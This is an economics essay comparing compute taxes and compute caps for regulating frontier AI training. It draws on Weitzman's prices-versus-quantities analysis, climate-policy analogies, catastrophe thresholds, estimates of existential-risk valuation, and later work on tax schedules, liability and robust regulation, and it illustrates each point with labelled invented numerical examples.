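Some discoveries move the danger of compute and the demand for it in opposite directions. Better methods for controlling a model could make it both safer and easier to sell, so developers would want more compute as compute became less dangerous. More efficient algorithms are harder to classify, since they make each operation more dangerous but might let developers reach their goals with fewer operations. So far, developers have used more compute as algorithms improved. This suggests a positive correlation between danger and demand, although rising investment could also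 explain the increase in compute.

### Harms that build up over time

Many economists prefer a carbon tax to a cap on emissions because carbon dioxide accumulates. Damage depends on the total in the atmosphere, and one year's emissions barely change that total. Each ton emitted in a given year therefore does almost the same harm, so the marginal damage curve for that year is nearly flat. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) describes the same reasoning for regulatory periods of five or ten years.

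Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, take the slope of yearly damage as the accumulated stock grows and multiply it by two factors before comparing it with v. The first factor is larger when the harm lasts longer. At a discount rate of 5 percent, harm that never fades counts 21 times as much as harm that lasts a year. The second factor is larger when shocks persist, because under a tax one year's excess then adds to the next instead of canceling out. Both factors favor a cap. For climate change, though, the yearly slope is so small that a tax still has several times the expected net benefits of a cap.

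Newell and Pizer also link the choice of instrument to the strictness of the limit, since both depend on the same slopes. A regulator who thinks damage is steep enough to justify a cap should usually want large cuts as well. In the one-year model, if marginal damage starts at zero and rises in a straight line, the cap is better exactly when the best limit cuts compute by more than half. Proposing a hard cap that cuts compute by a tenth would be inconsistent under those assumptions, because if a tenth were the best cut, a tax would be better. This result doesn't hold if harm begins only beyond a certain amount of compute, as in the steep version of the invented example, where the best cap cuts compute by only a third.

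For accumulating harms, Newell and Pizer find that a tax is generally better when the best policy cuts yearly output by less than about 40 percent. They make an exception when the existing stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow, or when benefits and costs diverge by more than 10 percent a year.

Training compute falls well within the first exception. At the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, cheaper hardware and larger investment together multiply compute by 3.75 each year. The stock of compute used in all earlier years is then only 36 percent of this year's flow. The stock would be twenty times the flow if compute grew by only 5 percent a year. If a cap stopped growth, a stock that large would take about two decades to build up. AI may well meet the second condition too, since both the value and the danger of compute could change by much more than 10 percent in a year.

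The danger also probably doesn't accumulate the way carbon does. Most of the worry is about the newest and most capable models, and last year's models add little to it. Nobody can recall stolen weights or published methods, but defenses improve and better models replace old ones, so even this part of the danger may fade within a few years. The harm therefore seems to depend more on how much compute is used for training each year than on the total accumulated over time, so the main argument for a carbon tax doesn't carry over.

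Safety research may accumulate as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models developers who use compute both to advance the frontier and to build up safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard. A unit of compute used for safety this year would then make later training less dangerous. This affects how much compute to allow, but it could make the damage curve either steeper or flatter, depending on how developers divide their compute between the two uses.

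The climate argument for a tax has weakened. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, accept that the yearly damage curve for carbon is nearly flat but show that a cap can still be better. An invention that makes clean energy cheaper this year also keeps it cheaper later. This lowers future emissions and the future stock of carbon, so a ton emitted today does less harm. The cost of cutting emissions and the damage they cause fall together, which is the positive correlation that favors a cap. The effect is stronger when firms adopt an invention slowly, because most of the savings come later. With plausible numbers for climate change, Karp and Traeger find that either a tax or a cap can be better.

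Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate*, explain that temporary shocks to the cost of cutting emissions favor a price, and permanent ones favor a quantity. For compute, a chip shortage or a year of easy funding is a temporary shock, while the discovery of a better training method is a permanent one. If discoveries are the most important shocks to the value of compute, then those shocks are mostly permanent, which is another reason to prefer a cap to the extent that the danger accumulates.

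### How steep the curves are for compute

No one seems to have directly estimated either slope for training compute. The indirect evidence is weak, and much of it depends on which danger the regulator has in mind.

Scaling results give a rough idea of how quickly marginal value falls. General performance tends to improve by similar steps each time developers multiply their compute by the same factor, so each added unit contributes less than the one before. If the money value of a model rose by the same amount with every doubling, the marginal value of compute would halve each time compute doubled. At the best cap in the invented example, that would make v $0.5 million instead of $1 million. But revenue may not follow performance this closely. If most customers choose the best model, the last units of compute could be worth nearly as much as the first, and v would be close to zero.

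The slope of the value curve can also be estimated from how buyers respond to price. At the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, the cost of an operation falls by a third each year while developers buy 3.75 times as many operations as the year before. If cheaper hardware were the only cause, a 1 percent fall in price would raise use by about 3.3 percent. That would mean a flat value curve, which favors a cap. But investors were also putting in more money because they expected more from AI, so the true response is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Separating the two effects would require a price change unrelated to demand, such as one caused by a new tax.

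The response also depends on how much time developers have. Weitzman pointed out that price and quantity controls give almost the same result when producers are near a fixed capacity. Developers can't build a data center within months, so their total compute is unlikely to rise quickly under a tax, but they can move chips they already have to final runs. Since experiments take up most research compute, a developer could make its next final run several times larger by postponing experiments. A tax on final runs alone would therefore give much looser control than a tax on all research compute.

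The size of the shocks is a little clearer. Irwin and colleagues argue against a FLOP tax because efficiency gains change what an operation is worth. If developers halve the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, the tax on those tokens also halves, although their economic effect is the same. This example is about running a model, but training algorithms also improve quickly. S is therefore probably large, which makes the choice between a tax and a cap more important but doesn't show which is better.

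*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds imperfect but currently one of the best ways to identify models that may be dangerous. This supports the view that harm rises with compute, but a threshold doesn't show how fast harm rises.

The kind of danger is more informative about the slope of marginal damage. If the main danger is accidents or theft, doubling the number of projects roughly doubles the expected harm, so marginal damage is flat and a tax is better, unless correlation reverses the choice. If danger grew in step with general performance, marginal damage would fall as compute increased. The case for a cap depends on danger rising faster than general performance, for example because a model can help with a biological attack only beyond a certain level of skill. Danger plausibly rises this way for the catastrophes that motivate a limit.

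Uncertainty about how developers will respond to a tax is a reason to lean towards a cap. In another footnote, Weitzman lets the regulator be unsure of the response to a price as well as the level of costs. In the notation used here, this multiplies d by 1 + k, where k is the variance of the response when its average is 1. Suppose d in the invented example is $0.9 million, so the tax is better by $20 million. If the response could easily be 45 percent stronger or weaker than expected, k is about 0.2 and the cap is better by $16 million. Hoel and Karp (2001) note that earlier work on accumulating pollutants had mostly assumed away this kind of uncertainty.

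Once a tax is in force, a regulator who has overestimated v will see compute swing much more than expected. If v in the invented example were $0.2 million instead of $1 million, the same $20 million shock would move compute by 100 units instead of 20, so developers could double their use in a good year. Even with gentle damage, the tax's expected advantage of $150 million over the cap would become a disadvantage of $250 million. The regulator would see the extra compute only after developers had decided to use it, and possibly after they had trained the models.

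Under a cap, the regulator can check its estimate of S by watching the allowance price. If the price swings by $40 million instead of $20 million, S is four times as large as the regulator thought. With gentle damage, choosing the cap then costs $600 million instead of $150 million. The regulator can also learn about v by changing the cap slightly. If ten extra allowances lower the price by $50 million instead of the expected $10 million, marginal value is five times as steep as the regulator assumed.

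Christoph recounts that regulators issued too many permits early in the European Union's carbon market. The price crashed, and critics declared the experiment a failure. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent. A wrong cap on compute might also be correctable, unless it was so loose that a catastrophe happened first.

Neither prices nor quantities reveal d, because developers respond to what compute is worth to them. A regulator who chose a tax believing that damage rises gently could see steady revenue and modest changes in compute for years and still be wrong about the danger. Evidence on d has to come from testing models and studying accidents.

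## Drawing the damage curve when the harm may be catastrophic

Nobody has measured how steeply the danger of training rises with compute, so a regulator has to build the marginal damage curve from beliefs. If there is a danger threshold, the regulator needs beliefs about where it lies and how large the loss would be if developers crossed it. Expected marginal damage is then the loss multiplied by the chance that the next unit of compute crosses the threshold.

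This section continues the invented example from the comparison of a single tax with a single cap. One more unit is still worth $50 million at 100 units and $1 million less with each further unit, give or take a shock of $20 million. The example now includes a catastrophe that would cost other people $10 trillion.

### A threshold at a known level

Suppose everyone knows that a catastrophe happens once training compute exceeds 100 units. Marginal damage is zero up to that point, the next unit causes $10 trillion in damage, and later units add nothing because the catastrophe has already happened.

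| | Cap of 100 units | Tax of $70 million | Tax of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used after a good shock | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Compute used after a bad shock | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Expected value of that compute | $10 billion | $9 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | 0 | 0 | $5,000 billion |

Under the $50 million tax, training compute crosses the threshold half the time. A $70 million tax keeps compute from ever crossing it, but after a bad shock it also prevents 40 units of safe and useful training, so on average it does $1 billion worse than the cap.

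Even that result overstates the tax's value, because it assumes the regulator knows the largest possible shock. If shocks follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, every tax leaves some chance of crossing the threshold. The best tax is then about $127 million a unit, which cuts average use to about 24 units and still leaves roughly one chance in 18,000 of catastrophe. After subtracting the expected damage, that tax is worth about $3 billion, while the cap is still worth $10 billion.

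The cap's advantage over the tax depends on the regulator knowing where the threshold is. If the regulator mistakenly sets the cap at 105 units, developers cross the threshold after either shock. If it makes the equivalent mistake with the tax, setting it at $65 million, they cross only after the good shock.

### A threshold somewhere in a range

Now suppose the regulator believes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 1,100 units. Each unit in that range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, so its expected damage is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion. This uncertainty makes the damage curve flat across the whole range, removing the steepness that favored the cap.

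Weitzman's slope formula, which would now favor the tax by $200 million, doesn't apply here because it assumes that marginal value and marginal damage meet near the amount developers use. The unit after the hundredth is worth $50 million to its developer, or $70 million after a good shock, but its expected damage to others is $10 billion. The best choice is therefore to stop at 100 units, the bottom of the range. Economists call this a corner solution because it is at the edge of a range rather than where two curves cross.

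The choice of instrument stops mattering at a corner. A cap of 100 units and a charge of $10 billion on every unit beyond the hundredth both hold developers at 100 units. Nobody pays the charge, and compute is the same under both instruments after either shock.

The charge must apply only above 100 units, however, because a charge from the first unit would also stop the 100 units that carry no risk. If the regulator instead followed the slope formula and taxed every unit at $50 million, developers would use 120 units after a good shock. The extra 20 units would be worth $1.2 billion to them and would carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $200 billion.

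The level of expected damage, rather than its slope, decides this case. The slope matters again only if the level is much lower. Suppose that crossing the threshold leads to catastrophe only one time in 1,000. Expected marginal damage is then $10 million a unit, and developers should go well beyond 100 units. A $10 million tax leads them to use the right amount, which is 160 units after a good shock and 120 after a bad one. The best cap, 160 units, is also right after a good shock, but after a bad one developers use 130 units, 10 too many, so the tax does $25 million better on average. The formula predicts $200 million because it assumes that developers always use the full cap. The slope starts to matter when the chance that crossing leads to catastrophe falls below about one in 200, the point at which a unit's expected damage equals the $50 million it is worth.

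### A bell-shaped belief

Few people would think the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. A regulator might have a best guess and consider positions further from it less likely. Expected marginal damage then follows a bell curve, rising towards the best guess and falling beyond it, because developers who have used that much compute have probably crossed the threshold already.

On the rising side, Weitzman's formula works fairly well. If the best guess is 285 units, with a standard deviation of 48, expected marginal damage at 100 units is about $50 million and rises by about $4 million with each unit. The steep damage curve in the earlier comparison had the same values, and there the formula gave the cap a $600 million advantage over the tax. Here the true advantage is about $735 million, because the curve bends upwards.

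The best cap lies almost four standard deviations below the best guess of the threshold. The chance that the threshold is below 100 units is about one in 17,000, but few regulators could defend a probability estimate that far from anything they have observed. If the true chance were one in 100, the cap would allow an expected loss of $100 billion in exchange for training worth $10 billion.

The formula can mislead badly on the falling side. Suppose the best guess for the threshold is 60 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the regulator acts before anyone has trained on that scale. Without a limit, developers would use about 150 units. Adding one more unit to those 150 does practically no expected damage, because developers would almost certainly be far past the threshold already. A regulator who looked only at marginal damage would see nothing to correct, even though the expected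 loss is close to the full $10 trillion.

The best limit is about 20 units, where marginal value meets marginal damage and marginal damage is rising. The two curves meet again at about 102 units, where marginal damage is falling steeply. The formula favors the tax by more than $4 billion there, but 102 units is a bad choice under either instrument, since society would do better with slightly more compute or slightly less. The regulator can't identify the best limit from the slopes alone and has to compare total value with total expected damage.

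### A hazard that rises with capability

Some dangers may have no threshold. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard that rises as models become more capable. The regulator can turn a hazard into a damage curve by multiplying the chance of catastrophe in a year by the loss, then calculating how much the product grows with one more unit of compute.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe rises by k percent when compute rises by 1 percent. Expected marginal damage is then k times the expected yearly loss, divided by the amount of compute. If k is 1 and the yearly chance is 0.05 percent at 100 units, each unit adds $50 million of expected damage and the marginal damage curve is flat, which favors the tax. If k is larger, the curve slopes upwards. With marginal damage still at $50 million, a k of 3 makes marginal damage rise as fast as marginal value falls,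 so the tax and the cap perform equally well. The cap is better if k is above 3, meaning that doubling compute multiplies the chance of catastrophe by more than eight.

This dividing line depends on the level of the hazard. If the yearly chance at 100 units is 1 percent and k is 3, the best limit is about 21 units. At that limit, the damage from each additional unit rises more than twelve times as fast as its value falls, so the cap is clearly better. If the chance is still 1 percent but k is 1, each unit does $1 billion of expected damage. No training in the example is worth that much, so the best limit is zero, which is another corner solution.

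For training compute, k depends on both how fast capability rises with compute and how fast danger rises with capability, and the second relationship is less well understood. A regulator who is told that "risk grows with scale" should therefore ask how much the risk changes when compute doubles.

### What catastrophes did to the comparison for climate

The economic models that favored a carbon tax assumed that damage rises gradually, and critics objected that the models left out catastrophe. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, included it in a model of the world economy and climate with more than a thousand possible states of nature. He then searched for the best tax path and the best tradable permit path from 2010 to 2060.

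When damage rose with the square of warming, the best tax was worth $138 billion and the best cap only $20 billion. With an exponent of 12 instead of 2, warming did little harm below three degrees Celsius and destroyed the economy above four, and the cap was worth over $600 billion more than the tax. That lead was less than 2 percent, because either instrument was worth over $34 trillion. The cap's lead did not exceed 10 percent at any exponent. The tax stayed ahead until the exponent reached 6, at which point six degrees of warming would cost nearly half of world output.

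One of Pizer's two explanations is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth so much that the cost of doing it inefficiently hardly matters. The invented example is an extreme case of this. With bell-shaped shocks and a known threshold, the best tax does $7 billion worse than the cap, but both avoid a loss of almost $10 trillion.

His other explanation is that a cap on emissions does not guarantee a particular temperature. Scientists don't know exactly how much carbon stays in the air or how much warming it causes, so a cap that reliably prevents three degrees has to be stricter than necessary in most cases, just as a tax does. A cap on training compute has the same weakness. Even if researchers knew which capability was dangerous, they would not know how many training operations it takes to reach, and estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from threefold to sixtyfold.

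Uncertainty about the threshold further weakens the case for a cap. When Pizer let the threshold vary around three degrees with a standard deviation of three degrees, the cliff became a smooth curve much like the original squared one. He kept the threshold fixed in his simulations, which favors the cap.

Two features of the study limit what a compute regulator can learn from it. Pizer's model has a finite number of states, so a high enough tax can rule out catastrophe in all of them, and he acknowledges that this might be impossible in reality. Carbon also builds up slowly. Even when catastrophe was known to occur at three degrees of warming, his best cap for 2010 was only about 25 percent below the one for gradual damage, because most of the emissions cuts could wait. If the danger comes from the newest models, a compute regulator can't count on having decades to tighten the cap.

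His advice to worry less about the instrument than about having a policy carries over, but it applies to the best tax, which was high. That tax began at $35 per ton of carbon and passed $500 by 2060, compared with $8 rising to $30 when damage was gradual. A legislature that accepts a tax but sets it at a tenth of the necessary rate gets little of the benefit.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

If the answer depends on the level of damage, the regulator needs a way to value the loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to assess safety rules. At that value, the $10 trillion loss in the invented example equals a million deaths, fewer than the 1.3 million that Jones attributes to Covid-19 in the United States. If all of the roughly 340 million Americans died, the loss would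 be $3,400 trillion.

That last figure is over a hundred times the country's yearly output, so no one could pay it. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people give up to avoid small risks, so the estimate is more reliable for small risks than for certain death. Jones therefore asks what people should pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. The answer is $100,000 each, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000), but people can spread that payment over many years.

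How much they should actually spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes that AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent within ten years, that half of this risk cannot be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also value one future generation as large as the present one.

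Jones then drew the uncertain parameters at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of such spending, which nobody knows. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a 0.3 percent mortality risk. This comparison shows only that people will make sacrifices on this scale, and Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

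A limit on compute has a different kind of drawback, because it holds back a technology that might make people much richer and healthier. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in return for those gains. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient that is 1 when each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and higher when later doublings add less.

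| Coefficient | Acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10% a year | If AI makes consumption infinite at once | If AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because years of life gained directly offset years of life lost. Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

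The last column also shows why the other curve, the value of compute, needs care. The $50 million in the invented example is what a unit of compute is worth to developers. If training brings forward cures that developers can't fully charge for, the unit is worth more to society, perhaps many times more. A regulator who counts every life lost in a catastrophe but none of the lives saved by better medicine will set the limit too low. At ten times the value, or $500 million, a unit would still be worth far less than the $10 billion in expected damage, but more than the $10 million in the low-risk case.

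Even so, a yearly limit sacrifices less than Jones's percentages might suggest. He compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas most proposed limits would delay the gains. He notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table implies.

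### Fat tails and insurance

A single figure such as $10 trillion leaves out the possibility of a far larger loss. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this possibility can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Because catastrophes are outside past experience, data can't establish how likely the worst ones are. An estimate that reflects this uncertainty has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size increases.

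Suppose that a loss ten times larger is always one-tenth as likely. Losses between $10 trillion and $100 trillion then add as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and so does each further tenfold range. The total therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. In Weitzman's model, the expected benefit of saving a little more for the future becomes infinite unless something bounds the worst loss. He bounds it with a parameter that resembles the value of a life but applies to civilization as a whole. The result then depends on that parameter, which is presumably very large and which nobody knows.

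Nordhaus (2010) replies that the result, which Weitzman named the dismal theorem, holds only in the special case where fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. The theorem also can't help a regulator choose between a cap of 80 units and a cap of 100 if every available policy leaves some chance of an unbounded loss, because the expected loss is then infinite under all of them. It is more useful as a warning that an estimate of catastrophic damage may depend more on the analyst's cutoff than on evidence.

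*GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2012) calculates the chance of extreme warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases (GHG), using thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions that give similar probabilities for moderate outcomes. At 700 parts per million, the chance of at least six degrees of warming is 14 percent with the thin tail and 15 percent with the fat one. The chance of at least twelve degrees is about 0.001 percent with the thin tail and 1.9 percent with the fat one. Two experts can therefore agree about everything within the range of experience and still differ almost two-thousandfold about the chance of catastrophe. The same could easily happen with AI, because researchers can test only the models that exist, not the ones that a limit would prevent.

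Weitzman concludes that the main reason to keep greenhouse gas concentrations low is to insure against disaster. He concedes that a low target differs from ordinary insurance because it makes disaster less likely and doesn't compensate anyone afterwards. The premium is the value people forgo by stopping early. This is a good argument for a strict limit on compute when the worst case is open-ended, but it doesn't show that the limit should be a cap, since a tax that reliably held compute to the same level would give the same protection.

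### Three views of the danger from AI

People who disagree about whether to use a tax or a cap for AI often disagree about which of these curves is right. Their estimates of the risk are far apart. Gan's scenarios assume a 25 or 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Jones's own baseline is 1 percent.

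Some expect the danger to be sudden. Calero expects this of catastrophic misuse and of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. He thinks these harms either happen or they don't, so he would address them with hard caps. Weitzman's reasoning supports this only if the regulator knows roughly where damage jumps. Otherwise the expected damage curve may be flat, and the argument for stopping rests on the size of the expected loss.

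Calero's other argument for caps still holds despite that objection. A regulator that has decided to prevent runs above a given size can forbid them, whereas with a tax it has to guess how much developers would pay to go ahead. Where the threshold is unknown, the regulator can avoid this guess by charging a prohibitive amount above the limit, but that charge would function as a cap.

Others expect harm that rises smoothly, such as unemployment or social disruption that people could adapt to if it came more slowly. Calero would use taxes for these harms. The worked curves support him as long as expected damage is of the same order as the value of compute and doesn't rise too steeply. For unemployment, he would tax the deployment of capable models, because the job losses come from their use. A tax on training would then have fewer smoothly rising harms to correct.

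Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is very low should favor a small tax or no limit. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent and Jones's other baseline figures stay the same, the best spending on mitigation falls to zero. Removing that risk would still be worth $10,000 a person, and spending falls to zero only because Jones assumes that money reduces the risk slowly. A measure about three times as effective would be worth paying for. In the invented example, someone who thinks that crossing the threshold leads to catastrophe one time in 1,000 should favor the $10 million tax, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten should want to stop at 100 units, even though both believe the damage curve is flat.

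## Testing the choice against richer taxes and worst cases

Weitzman's formula compares one tax rate with one cap, but a tax can have many rates, as income tax does when it takes a larger share of higher incomes. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that Weitzman's case for a cap depends on ruling such taxes out. They claim that if the rate can rise with the harm, a tax beats a cap even when the regulator is unsure how much harm the activity does.

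Two newer papers find that a quantity limit can be the best choice even when the regulator can use any tax, because they assume the regulator doesn't know some of the probabilities. A third paper, which mainly compares limits with flat taxes, finds that taxes fall short when developers see less danger than the regulator does.

### A tax that rises with the harm

In the steep version of the invented example, at 100 units of compute, one more unit is worth $50 million and does $50 million of expected harm. Each further unit is worth $1 million less and does $4 million more harm, and a shock raises or lowers the value by $20 million. Suppose a single developer does all the training, and the regulator charges it nothing for the first 96 units, $50 million for each of the next 8, and $100 million for each unit after that.

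After a good shock, the developer values those 8 units at between $66 million and $74 million each. It buys all 8 and then stops, because the next unit is worth less than $100 million. After a bad shock, the first of the 8 is worth only $34 million, so the developer stops at 96.

| | Cap of 100 units | Tax of $50 million | Three-step schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used after a good shock | 100 | 120 | 104 |
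| Compute used after a bad shock | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Expected loss compared with the ideal | $40 million | $640 million | 0 |

The three-step schedule gives a perfect result only because the example has two possible shocks. If the shocks followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the schedule would lose about $12 million, and the cap would still lose $40 million.

If the total charge for any amount of compute equals the harm the regulator expects from that amount, the developer will choose the amount that maximizes its own gain minus expected harm. A benevolent dictator who knew the developer's business as well as the developer does would choose the same amount. Uncertainty about harm doesn't weaken this argument, because the dictator wouldn't know the true harm either. A cap can at most match the best tax schedule, because it is itself a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to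 the limit and a prohibitive rate beyond it.

For catastrophic harm, the best tax schedule may work just like a cap. The $10 billion charge on each unit beyond the hundredth worked this way when the danger threshold was uncertain. Kaplow and Shavell's objection matters more for harms that rise gradually.

Even then, the schedule's gain over the better of the two simple instruments is modest. In the invented example, it is $40 million with steep damage and $10 million with gentle damage. It can't exceed $100 million, which it reaches when damage rises exactly as fast as value falls. Choosing the wrong simple instrument costs much more, $600 million with steep damage. The schedule is attractive mainly because the regulator no longer has to make that choice. To set the schedule, the regulator needs to know only the expected harm, whereas setting the best single tax or cap also requires knowing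 what compute is likely to be worth.

That attraction fades if value and danger rise together. Kaplow and Shavell think the two are usually unrelated, because how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the cost of controlling it. But an AI discovery can make models both more useful and more dangerous. A developer's demand for extra compute then suggests that compute has become more dangerous, so the charge should rise faster than the harm curve alone implies. With gentle damage, and a correlation of 0.5 between equally large shocks to value and harm, the best rate rises by $1.5 million with each unit instead of $0.25 million.

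If the link between compute's value and its harm is strong enough, the best tax schedule is equivalent to a cap. When a discovery raises the expected harm of a unit of compute by at least as much as it raises the unit's value, the developer should use no more compute than before. No tax schedule can make a developer use less compute when compute is worth more to it, so the best schedule keeps compute fixed, as a cap does. If the shock to harm has a standard deviation of $80 million, a correlation of 0.25 is enough. A tax can then at best match a cap, although Kaplow and Shavell say that a suitably adjusted tax would still be superior in the correlated case.

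### Many developers and one total

Kaplow and Shavell's proof covers a single firm. It extends easily to harm that depends on the size of each model, because the regulator can apply the tax schedule to each model separately. It is harder to apply when the harm depends on developers' total compute, because the right charge for one developer's next unit then depends on how much compute the others use.

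Their solution is to add up the total at the end of each period, about a week, and charge every firm the marginal harm at that total. They expect firms to learn to predict the charge well after a modest number of periods, as firms already do with input prices. But training runs take months, and total compute has been growing several-fold a year, so developers would have few comparable periods to learn from. With steep damage, a developer that misjudged the total by 4 units would misjudge the charge by $16 million a unit.

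Having only a few large developers creates another problem. If a developer using 40 of the 100 units adds one more, the rate rises by $4 million per unit, which adds $160 million to its bill for the original 40, on top of the charge for the new unit. It would therefore use much less compute than it should. The regulator can avoid this by billing each developer only for the harm its compute adds to the harm from everyone else's. If the regulator instead adjusts a flat rate each year, a large developer may use less compute this year to get a lower rate next year. Kaplow and Shavell concede that firms might behave strategically in this way, and that the result would then generally fall short of the ideal.

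Unlike a flat tax, a rate that rises with each developer's own use also gives companies a reason to split up. Under the three-step schedule, one company that uses 104 units pays $400 million, while two companies that use 52 units each pay nothing.

Kaplow and Shavell also describe a form of allowance that avoids the need to guess the right total. Each allowance has a number and a usage fee equal to the marginal harm of that unit. In the steep example, the fee is $34 million for allowance 96 and $66 million for allowance 104. After a good shock, developers use every allowance up to number 104. Allowance 96 then sells for $32 million, so buying and using it costs $66 million, the same as the fee for allowance 104. After a bad shock, developers use only the allowances up to number 96. Roberts and Spence had analyzed allowances of this kind in 1976.

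Trading therefore leads to the right total without any developer having to predict what the others will do. Kaplow and Shavell think the scheme would also prevent firms from gaming later adjustments. But in a market with few rivals, a developer might buy cheap allowances and leave them unused to slow its competitors.

### When no developer could pay

No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so this rules out charges collected after the catastrophe but not those collected before it.

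A charge for expected harm is due before anything goes wrong. If the next unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, the charge is $10 billion. A developer that values the unit at $50 million won't buy it, so the charge works even if the developer doesn't have $10 billion.

Liability for actual harm works much less well. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and would lose all of them in a catastrophe. If one more unit of compute adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the developer expects to lose $20 million by using it. It will therefore use the unit if it is worth $50 million, although the expected harm to others is $10 billion.

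An advance charge fails in the same way if the regulator collects it too late. A developer that trains first and gets its bill at the end of the year can gamble on a large run and go bankrupt if the run disappoints. Kaplow and Shavell's end-of-period charge is therefore least reliable when it is highest. The regulator could ask for a deposit or require developers to pay for allowances before training starts.

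*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models how developers test and release AI systems when their ability to pay is limited. A developer can offer a system to a small group of users, learn about its effects, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. Taxes can't exceed the developer's revenue in the same period. Under this limit, charges for actual damage fail at both the testing and release stages, even if everyone agrees about the risks. Advance charges for expected damage lead to the right decision about full release but the wrong amount of testing. Limits on the number of users work at both stages.

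Compulsory insurance would also collect the cost in advance, but only if insurers are willing to cover the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

### Developers who think the danger is small

Guerreiro and colleagues focus mainly on disagreement between developers and the regulator. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the regulator about the harm to others, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

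Suppose, with invented figures, that a project is worth $500 million to its developer and would do $10 billion of damage if it went wrong. The regulator thinks the chance of this is 10 percent, and the developer thinks it is 1 percent. If the developer is liable for the actual damage and able to pay for it, the developer expects to owe $100 million and goes ahead, although the regulator expects $1 billion of damage. Charging the developer $1 billion in advance would stop the project whatever the developer believed about the risk.

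Advance charges still fall short in the model for two reasons. A developer may suffer part of the harm itself, so one that already worries about it needs a smaller charge than one that doesn't. Optimistic developers also expect good test results, so they value testing too highly and test on too many people. The regulator could correct for both if it knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bills. With a flat charge per user, the regulator can get the final release decision right but can only set the testing charge to suit the average developer.

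Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of test users and then approve or reject the full release based on the results. In their model, this achieves the ideal outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe.

This is a strong argument against relying on liability, but a weaker one against a compute tax, which a government can collect in advance. The comparison also assumes a flat tax, the same restriction that Kaplow and Shavell criticized in Weitzman's work. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax with sudden jumps could have the same effects as their limits.

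The recommendation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* has also changed over time. According to its abstract, the 2023 version found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough. Combining testing with liability came close to the ideal when testing was cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the damage. A regulator should be wary of a ranking that depends so much on the model's details.

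Approval before release also comes too late for harms that happen during training or after someone steals an AI system's weights. When a release can't be reversed, testing loses its value in the model, and the best rule is to allow the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Deciding whether to start a dangerous training run is closer to this irreversible case.

### Not knowing who is dangerous

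Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, lets the regulator use any price schedule but gives it less information. The regulator knows the demand for a product and the average harm per unit, but not whether the people who want the product most also do the most harm with it. Kang looks for the schedule with the best result in the worst case.

The best policy for limiting the worst-case harm from a product is a ceiling on how much each user may have, with no charge below it. Under any price schedule, the users who want the product most buy the most. In the worst case, they also cause all the harm, so the only way to reduce it is to lower the largest amount a user can have. Charging smaller users would cost them money without improving the worst case.

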